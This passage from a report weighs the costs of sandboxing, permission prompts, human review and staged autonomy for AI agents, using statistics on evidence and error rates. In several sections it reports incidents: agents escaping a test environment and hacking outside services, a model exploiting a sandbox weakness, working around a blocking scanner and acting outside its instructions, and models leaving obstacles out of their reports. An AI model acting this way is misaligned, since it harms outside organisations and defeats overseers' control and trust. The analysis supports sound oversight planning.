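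Often the firm can compromise by having the agent prepare the change and a person carry it out, as the engineers do with the bug reports. If that takes $40 of someone's time per task, the firm keeps $60 on each live task and $1,500 a week overall, or 88%. The person may also notice a mistake, but only if they understand what they are doing and don't just copy the agent's instructions.

Limits also cost money to set up and maintain. If the test environment takes $200 a week to maintain, the 25 tasks that use it bring in a net $300 instead of $500. A firm can easily underestimate how much work a limit prevents, because work that nobody attempts leaves no record. Logging the requests that the software refuses would help. If the agent requests live access 20 times a week and the firm assumed five, the limit costs more than the firm thinks.

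### Why most deployed agents stop within ten steps

Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents between 28 July and 29 October 2025. Of 306 valid responses, 86 described systems in production or in a pilot with real users. Among the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Pan and colleagues also reported that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation.

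The 74% is the share of respondents who used human evaluation at all, since they could choose more than one method. In the same question, 52% said they used an AI model as a judge and 42% said they used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered, so chance alone could put the true share using human evaluation anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through events and professional networks, and they don't present the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

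The short runs could reflect caution or weak models. Interviews with the 20 teams behind deployed agents suggest that many of the limits were deliberate. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that developers had set in advance. One agent, for example, looked up a patient's insurance coverage, reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identified risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests. Its choice suggests that developers will accept longer runs when mistakes do little harm and are easy to detect.

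But the teams were cautious largely because the models were unreliable. They said they limited steps because the problems were complex, agents' plans were unpredictable and responses had to be quick. In the survey, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

Unreliable agents need short runs because each step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and one failure ruins the task, a 10-step run succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step run only 36%. If the failure rate per step fell from 2% to 0.5%, the agent could run for about 40 steps and still succeed 82% of the time. A firm that kept a 10-step cap after such an improvement would be acting out of caution.

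The survey can't show whether firms have done so, because the models that teams named in interviews, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are now well over a year old. Some runs may also be short for reasons unrelated to either explanation. More than nine in ten of the deployed agents served people directly, and an agent that answers a user's question in four steps and waits for the next one has finished its task.

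Pan and colleagues think that teams may deliberately keep human checks even as models improve. They also found that a new model can break a workflow built around an old one, which forced some teams to run both. A better model is therefore a reason to test longer runs. A firm can loosen the cap as evidence accumulates, but it shouldn't assume that it can safely drop the old limits on the day of the upgrade.

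### Fewer permission requests in isolation

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that isolating Claude Code reduced its permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The agent could run commands freely within set folders and connect only to approved servers. If it tried to go beyond either boundary, the user was notified and could allow or refuse the attempt. This is the clearest measurement of how much review a limit saves, but it comes from the company that sells the product.

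If a developer gets 100 approval requests a day and spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes 50 minutes. If isolation cuts the number of requests by 84%, it takes eight. The remaining requests may also deserve more attention, since they concern actions that cross a boundary. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of requests. If those were all among the 16% left after isolation, users would reject almost one in five of the requests they still saw, and approval would feel less like a formality. This is only a possibility, because nobody has published the rejection rate for the remaining requests.

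Anthropic also doesn't say how many developers or sessions the 84% figure covers, or whether the agent completed as many tasks as before. It says isolation reduced the requests "safely", but gives no error rates. The figure dates from October 2025, before auto mode began approving many actions without asking. Auto mode would now remove some of the same requests, so a firm can't add the two reductions together.

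The network and folder limits are both necessary. Without the network limit, an agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page could send private files to an attacker. If its folder access were not limited too, it could change system files and remove the network limit. In the web version of Claude Code, passwords stay outside the isolated environment, and a separate service checks that the agent sends its changes only to the configured branch.

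Anthropic's documentation lists some risks that isolation doesn't remove. The simplest option restricts only the commands the agent runs, while its file-editing tools and connections to other software still work directly on the user's computer. Stricter options isolate the whole agent. But any agent with a network connection can still leak what it can read, and any agent that can write to a project can damage its code. So although isolation reduces the number of approvals during the work, the finished change still needs review as much as before.

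### Withheld tools and success on permitted work

There is less evidence on how often agents fail because a firm has withheld a tool. A firm can test this by running the same past tasks with and without the tool. If the agent completes 90 of 100 tasks with the tool and 84 without it, and each completed task is worth $20, withholding the tool costs $120 per 100 tasks. A gap that small could be due to chance, so the firm would need to run several hundred tasks before relying on the result.

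OpenAI's restrictions on cybersecurity work offer some evidence, though not a number. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, as the company's first model to reach its Critical level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch users could have the model review code for security problems but not create exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. OpenAI planned to open the most advanced functions to a group of testers first and then to more people doing defensive work.

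On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*). But on 17 November it released two general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with stricter default limits than before. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the stricter limits may restrict some security testing as well as vulnerability research.

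The stricter limits also affected work that OpenAI meant to allow. OpenAI acknowledged that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra on permitted cybersecurity tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). A firm that counted only the forbidden tasks would therefore underestimate the cost of such a limit. Suppose a security company has 100 tasks worth $50 each, and the limit forbids ten of them, which costs the company $500. If the agent also becomes 5% less productive on the other 90, the company loses another $225.

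This is weaker evidence than a test on identical tasks with one tool removed would give. OpenAI changed the model and the limits together, so some of the difference could come from the model. The evidence also concerns a model that refuses requests, whereas a firm that withholds a tool usually leaves the agent's other abilities unchanged.

### Limits that failed or came late

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test environment was itself a limit on what the agents could do, and after it failed, OpenAI put much broader limits on other work. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, but had to examine each workload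 separately to decide whether it could resume.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other workloads couldn't restart until staff had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI would have had to pay for those environments anyway, but if it had built them earlier, it could have moved the work gradually instead of stopping it first.

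OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. At that rate, monitoring the $60 task from earlier would add $0.60 to the agent's $3 computing cost, far less than the $10 cost of a ten-minute review. The 20% doesn't include the cost of the staff who respond to alerts. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI's teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

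A second stop followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and other work in which those models used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had set agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and had fixed the weaknesses they found.

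The pause has ended, but a permanent limit has replaced it. The models now train without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

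In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived nearly two months later. In the meantime, customers went without the improvement GPT-6.1 Astra would have offered over GPT-6 Astra, a much smaller loss than the full value of the model.

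The reporting problem persisted after the replacement. According to Infobae, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 says that both new models more often leave the obstacles they met out of reports on their work. A firm using them therefore has less reason to rely on their summaries instead of checking the work itself, and more reason to set limits that don't depend on the agent's honesty.

There appears to be no published estimate of how much value is lost to these pauses and restrictions. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below its internal target, and links the shortfall largely to a weak reception for GPT-6.2. These later figures can't be used to estimate the loss, because nobody has separated sales lost while customers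 waited for the release from disappointing sales after it.

A firm can still estimate what a stop would cost its own business. For the agent with $1,700 of tasks a week, an 11-day stop would cost about $2,670 if nobody caught up on the missed work. Reviewing the five live tasks costs $75 a week, so it would pay for itself by preventing one such stop every 35 weeks. Barring live access costs $500 a week, so it would have to prevent one about every five weeks to break even. Both measures would be worth more if the firm also counted harm to outsiders whose systems the agent might reach.

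## Removing review in stages

Staged autonomy means starting an agent under full review and removing review step by step as evidence of its reliability accumulates. The formula for the best autonomy share requires a known value for the harm per action, but nobody knows that value yet for a new agent. A person who reviews the new agent's work catches some errors and also gives the firm a record of how often the agent makes them. Early review is therefore partly an investment, because a good record lets the firm stop paying for most of the reviews.

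### Four stages

| Stage | What a person reviews | What must be shown to move up | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every task, before it takes effect | So few errors that reviewing every task costs more than it saves | (lowest stage) |
| Review of exceptions | Tasks that a rule flags, plus a few of the others | Few errors among the tasks the rule doesn't flag | A serious error in an unflagged task |
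| Sampled review | A random share of finished work | A steady error rate, and alarms that catch planted errors | More errors in the sample than the limit allows |
| Monitoring only | Alerts, complaints and unusual runs | (highest stage) | A serious incident, or a new model, tool or kind of work |

Oversight can remain strict in the second stage if the rule flags every consequential action, but it can't remain strict in the third. A firm without a good rule for flagging tasks can go straight from full review to sampling.

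*Soei* (2026) proposes a similar series of stages for programming agents. At first a person approves the agent's edits, then reviews only the claims that software couldn't verify, then audits samples, and finally only sets the policy and reads the audits. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) proposes promoting agents that look after computer networks once they have had a high success rate and few human overrides for a minimum period.

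*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a person must also sign off each promotion, while demotion is automatic. To be promoted, an agent must have a correction rate that is both low and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. Taken literally, the second condition would hold back an agent that had never needed a correction, so a low rate seems a better test than a falling one. The paper's small pilot tested how to score and improve an agent's output, but didn't test whether these promotion rules work.

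Before the firm moves to reviewing only exceptions, it needs evidence about the tasks it will stop checking. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a way to get it. In a pilot, an automated verifier checks each answer against a pass mark that varies at random, and experts judge answers that passed. The firm then chooses the rule that releases the most answers while keeping the error rate among them below a limit. It might set the limit at 1% and accept a 5% chance of choosing a rule that exceeds it.

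### The rule of three

How many tasks without an error are enough? If the agent's true error rate is e and the tasks are independent, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the 3/n approximation the rule of three. The table uses the exact formula, which gives a smaller bound than 3/n when n is small.

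| Clean tasks | Cost at $10 a review | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | 26% |
| 30 | $300 | 9.5% |
| 60 | $600 | 4.9% |
| 300 | $3,000 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | $30,000 | 0.1% |

Some firms let an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, point out that ten approvals can't rule out an error rate of 25.9%. Ten trials are too few to tell an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails, but this doesn't mean the next action has a one-in-four chance of failing.

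A single error lengthens the trial considerably. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two do. For a 1% limit with 95% confidence, the same method gives 299, 473 and 628. Even a good agent will often need the longer trial, because one that gets 0.3% of tasks wrong has only a 41% chance of completing 300 without an error.

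Taneja and Weber's own software resets the count to zero after every rejection. For a 2% limit it requires 149 approvals in a row, which they calculate would take 965 approvals on average for an agent whose true error rate is exactly 2%. An agent that errs 0.2% of the time would need only about 174. A bigger problem with resetting is that an agent at the limit will eventually pass if the firm keeps giving it new attempts. Keeping the whole record and using the longer targets is safer, although checking at several points still raises the chance of a wrong promotion somewhat above 5%.

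*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of a kind of failure that hasn't yet appeared. The bound stays valid however often the firm checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. This would suit a firm that has already dealt with the failures it knows about.

### What the evidence costs

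The error limit should come from the break-even rule. Ignoring delay, it is worth reviewing every task as long as the error rate is above

r / (d × (L − w))

If a review costs $10, the reviewer catches every error, and an undetected error costs $1,000 more than redoing the task, the limit is a 1% error rate. By the rule of three, the firm needs about 3(L − w)/r clean reviews to show that review no longer pays. Those reviews cost about 3(L − w) in total, or $3,000 in this example. The detection rate drops out of the formula because a reviewer who misses half of the errors provides half as much evidence but is also worth half as much to keep.

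For an error that costs $200, the evidence costs $600. For the online shop's $40,000 deletion, the evidence costs about $120,000, or 60,000 reviews at $2 each. At one deletion a day, the trial would last 164 years. Taneja and Weber also keep review in place for such actions, but for a different reason. Their software always requires review for 13 of its 33 kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to access rights, because an irreversible action can't be undone even if the agent has a clean record.

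### What the firm gets back

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a week, each review costs $10, and a new model replaces the old one after seven weeks. Reviewing every task would cost $7,000. If the firm reviews all 300 tasks in the first three weeks, for $3,000, and finds them clean, it can check 10% of the work for the remaining four weeks, for $400. The total is $3,400, a saving of $3,600, or 51%. If the model stayed in use for 26 weeks, the firm would save 80%.

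These savings don't subtract the cost of errors that get through. During the four weeks of sampling, 360 tasks take effect without review. If the agent's true error rate is 0.3%, about one of them is wrong, and the net saving is about $2,500. If the true rate is 1%, which is the break-even limit, the errors cost $3,600 and cancel the saving. If the trial finds one error, the firm has to review 473 tasks in full, which takes nearly five weeks, and the total rises to about $4,960.

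At 30 tasks a week, the agent has done only 210 tasks when the new model arrives. Even with a perfect record, the bound is still 1.4%, so the agent never qualifies and the firm pays for full review for all seven weeks. The agent may be just as reliable as the busier one, but the firm can't find out in time. If an error costs only $200 more than redoing the task, the limit is 5%. The agent can then qualify after 60 tasks, and review over the seven weeks costs about $750 instead of $2,100.

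### How a clean record can mislead

A firm has to measure the agent's error rate before the reviewer's corrections. If an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong and the reviewer fixes nine in ten of those errors, customers see an error rate of 1%, which will rise to 10% when the reviewer leaves. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that a period without errors under review may reflect the reviewer's work rather than the agent's, and that they know no way to tell the two apart from approval records alone. Recording the agent's first attempts, including those that needed only a small correction, solves part of the problem.

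Tasks that needed no corrections may still contain errors that the reviewer missed. If the reviewer catches half of all errors, 300 apparently clean tasks support an upper limit of 2% on the error rate, not 1%. A reviewer's confidence is no safeguard, since the participants studied by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues missed many errors and were often confident about the answers they had wrongly accepted. Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors from time to time, because few corrections can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking.

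Assumptions about reviewers' accuracy also affect how much work an agent can do alone. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people resolved 80% of the hospital cases correctly instead of 90%, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points. Under the 80% assumption, every case went to a person in 311 of the 496 review policies they examined.

The tasks in the trial may also be easier than the ones that follow. Suppose 285 of the 300 clean tasks were routine and 15 were hard. For the hard tasks alone, the upper bound on the error rate is 18%. If half of next month's work is hard, the overall error rate could be around 9%, even though the trial seemed to show that it was at most 1%.

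The same applies when the agent starts using its results differently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that good analysis doesn't show that an agent can safely act on it, and that sandbox results apply only to the sandbox. An agent that has picked the right refund 300 times has not shown that it pays each refund only once. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a review of agents that interpret satellite images in emergencies, finds that reliability falls once a task takes more than a few tool calls, so success on short tasks shouldn't qualify an agent for long ones.

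*Soei* proposes qualifying the agent separately for each kind of task, as do Weber and Taneja. This remedy multiplies the evidence needed. With five kinds of task and a 1% limit for each, the firm needs 1,500 clean tasks, which take 15 weeks at 100 a week, but the model is in use for only seven. It makes more sense to separate only the kinds that differ a lot in difficulty or in how serious an error would be. Separate tests also give the agent more chances to pass by luck. If a firm tests 100 kinds of action and the agent's error rate is exactly at the limit in all of them, the agent will still pass about five of the tests.

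Similar tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of varied tasks. If layout causes the errors, 300 invoices from ten suppliers who each use one fixed layout are closer to ten tests than to 300.

### Carrying evidence over to a new model

When the vendor replaces the model, the firm has to decide how much of the old record should count. Counting all of it assumes that the new model makes no mistakes the old one didn't make. If the firm counts none of it, an agent with 30 tasks a week stays under full review forever, because each model is replaced before the agent qualifies. If each old clean task counts as half a task, the 210 tasks from the first seven weeks count as 105, and the new model needs 195 more. That takes six and a half weeks, so the agent qualifies a few days before the next replacement. If the old tasks count in full, it qualifies after three weeks.

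The discount of one half is arbitrary. A firm could estimate a better discount by checking how well each model's error rate predicted the next model's, but it would need data from several upgrades.

Replaying past tasks is usually a better way to shorten the trial. If the new model repeats 300 stored tasks at $3 each and a person reviews only the 30 results that differ from the approved ones, the test costs $1,200 instead of $3,000 and takes a day or two instead of weeks. This works best when software can compare the results, because if every answer is worded differently, a person may have to read most of them.

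A short replay may not show whether the new model performs well enough. *AgentAssay* (2026) recommends three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, its success rate could still be as low as 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. A firm that gets this result should keep the new model under full review for longer, even if the vendor's tests show an improvement.

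### Noticing that an agent has got worse

Sampling is cheap, but it is slow to reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose the rate rises to 5% and the firm checks 10% of tasks with perfect detection. The chance that a given task is both wrong and in the sample is 0.5%, so the reviewer finds the first error after 200 tasks on average. By then the agent has made about nine other errors that went unnoticed. At 100 tasks a week and $1,000 an error, finding the first error takes two weeks, and the unnoticed errors cost $9,000. If the reviewer catches only half the errors in the sample, finding the first one takes 400 tasks on average, and about 19 errors go unnoticed.

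If the agent got worse just as sampling began, there is a 13% chance that four weeks of samples would contain no errors.

One error in the sample doesn't prove a decline either, since an agent with a 1% error rate would produce one about every ten weeks. The firm can review the next 60 tasks in full, for $600, and return the agent to full review if two or more are wrong. This rule would return an agent with a 5% error rate to full review 81% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate 12% of the time. If errors are expensive, the firm should go back to full review at once and investigate afterwards.

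Some changes justify more review before any error appears. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that databases move, data formats change and software tools get updates while an agent is in service. Checking every task for a few days after such a change costs much less than waiting for a 10% sample to reveal a problem.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* says that demotion can reasonably be faster than promotion, with a waiting period before the agent can move up again so that it doesn't keep switching between stages. The firm also needs reviewers available when it demotes an agent. Full review of 100 tasks a week takes about 17 hours, and if the reviewers have moved to other jobs, the firm can only stop the agent or let it continue unreviewed.

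### How people relax review in practice

Few users run trials like these, but the Claude Code users in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy did relax review gradually. After 750 sessions, they approved every action automatically about twice as often as in their first 50, though they also interrupted the agent more often. The default at the time was manual approval, so some of the change may just be users finding the setting they prefer.

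As a rough guide, the rule of three lets a user who has had 50 sessions without a serious error exclude an error rate above about 6% per session. After 750 such sessions, the user can exclude a rate above 0.4%, provided that the model and the work haven't changed and the user would have noticed a serious error. The experienced users may therefore have had good reason to relax, but the newcomers who approved everything automatically had very little evidence of their own.

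Anthropic measured run length by date rather than by users' experience. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it, and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. But a long run may still end in a wrong result. Anthropic's internal figures are more relevant because they also measure success. Between August and December, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

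Data from Anthropic's business customers are less reassuring. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests two explanations: approving each step becomes impractical in long tasks, and complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Whatever the reason, people were involved less often in complex tasks, where an agent's record on easy tasks is least useful for predicting how it will perform.

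Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It measured how much the agent did after each instruction, but not approvals or interruptions. An instruction led to about five actions when the person seemed to be a novice at the task, and about 12 when they seemed to be an expert. Much of that gap reflects differences in their work and other circumstances. After controlling for these, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the number of actions, or about 41% in total.

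Experts also got better results. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people with at least intermediate expertise did so in 28 to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time and novices only 4%. An agent's track record under an expert may therefore not predict how well it will do under a beginner.

Neither study shows whether it was safe to reduce review. Anthropic's models classified the sessions, and "verified success" could mean that tests passed, that the user saved the work or that the user said it was right. Work with a silent defect would meet all three criteria, and Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the work afterwards. Users who had a bad early experience may also have left before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. Measuring safety would require an audit of comparable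 finished work done with and without approval.

### OpenAI restores a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company reduced a model's autonomy and later restored part of it. OpenAI had given a limited group of staff access to the model, which could work on its own for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it followed a public project's instructions instead, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and opened a pull request on GitHub. In another case it worked around a scanner that had blocked it. Earlier models usually gave up at such barriers, so the existing tests hadn't covered this behaviour.

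OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs and gave users a better view of its actions. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run, because a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement seems generous in one case, where the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI published no detection rate or false alarm rate, and it acknowledges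 that the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay.

The sequence is still a good example of staged autonomy, since OpenAI started with a small group and tested the repairs on past failures before restoring access. On 20 July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The same day, it shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the pauses of that summer followed. A few weeks without serious circumvention by one model were not evidence about the rest of OpenAI's agents, though the compromise doesn't show that the restored model's monitor had failed.

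OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the previous six months, over half of the company's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help, since an intervention could be a correction or just extra information. But it does suggest that a firm shouldn't move tasks of this length to monitoring alone just because the agent's success rate is high, since many of the successes included help from a person.

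### Removing review too early or too late

Companies may stop reviewing agents' work because of competition or habit, long before the evidence justifies it. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, calls this the adoption paradox, because checking the AI becomes harder to justify as it grows more capable, even though the checks matter more. A manager with a deadline can see the hours that review takes but not the errors it would have prevented. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a shrinking share of pull requests as the number grew. Approval fatigue can also reduce review without anyone deciding to change the rules.

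Anthropic replies that requiring approval of every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Once an agent rarely makes mistakes, reviewing all its work can cost more than it saves. For an agent with a 0.1% error rate, reviewing the 90 tasks a week that a 10% sample would skip costs $900 and prevents about $90 of losses. It also takes reviewers' attention away from riskier work.

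In this example, keeping full review for a good agent wastes $810 a week. Dropping it for an agent that errs 5% of the time saves $900 but lets through $4,500 of errors, a net loss of $3,600. If those were the only two possibilities, the firm would have to be at least 82% sure that the agent was the good one before dropping review. The usual 95% standard may therefore be too strict for cheap, correctable errors, and a firm that applies it everywhere will pay for review it doesn't need. Even 95% may be too lenient for expensive errors or errors that hurt outsiders.

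The objection seems stronger as a description of what firms do, and the reply as a warning against making full review permanent. A firm can guard against both mistakes if, before the trial starts, it writes down the error limit, the number of tasks and who will sign off. If the agent then meets the test, the firm should relax review on schedule. Without such a rule, the firm is likely to decide based on how busy it is.

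The rule also has to cover every agent that could do the work, because employees whose agent goes back to full review may switch to one that nobody has tested. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.
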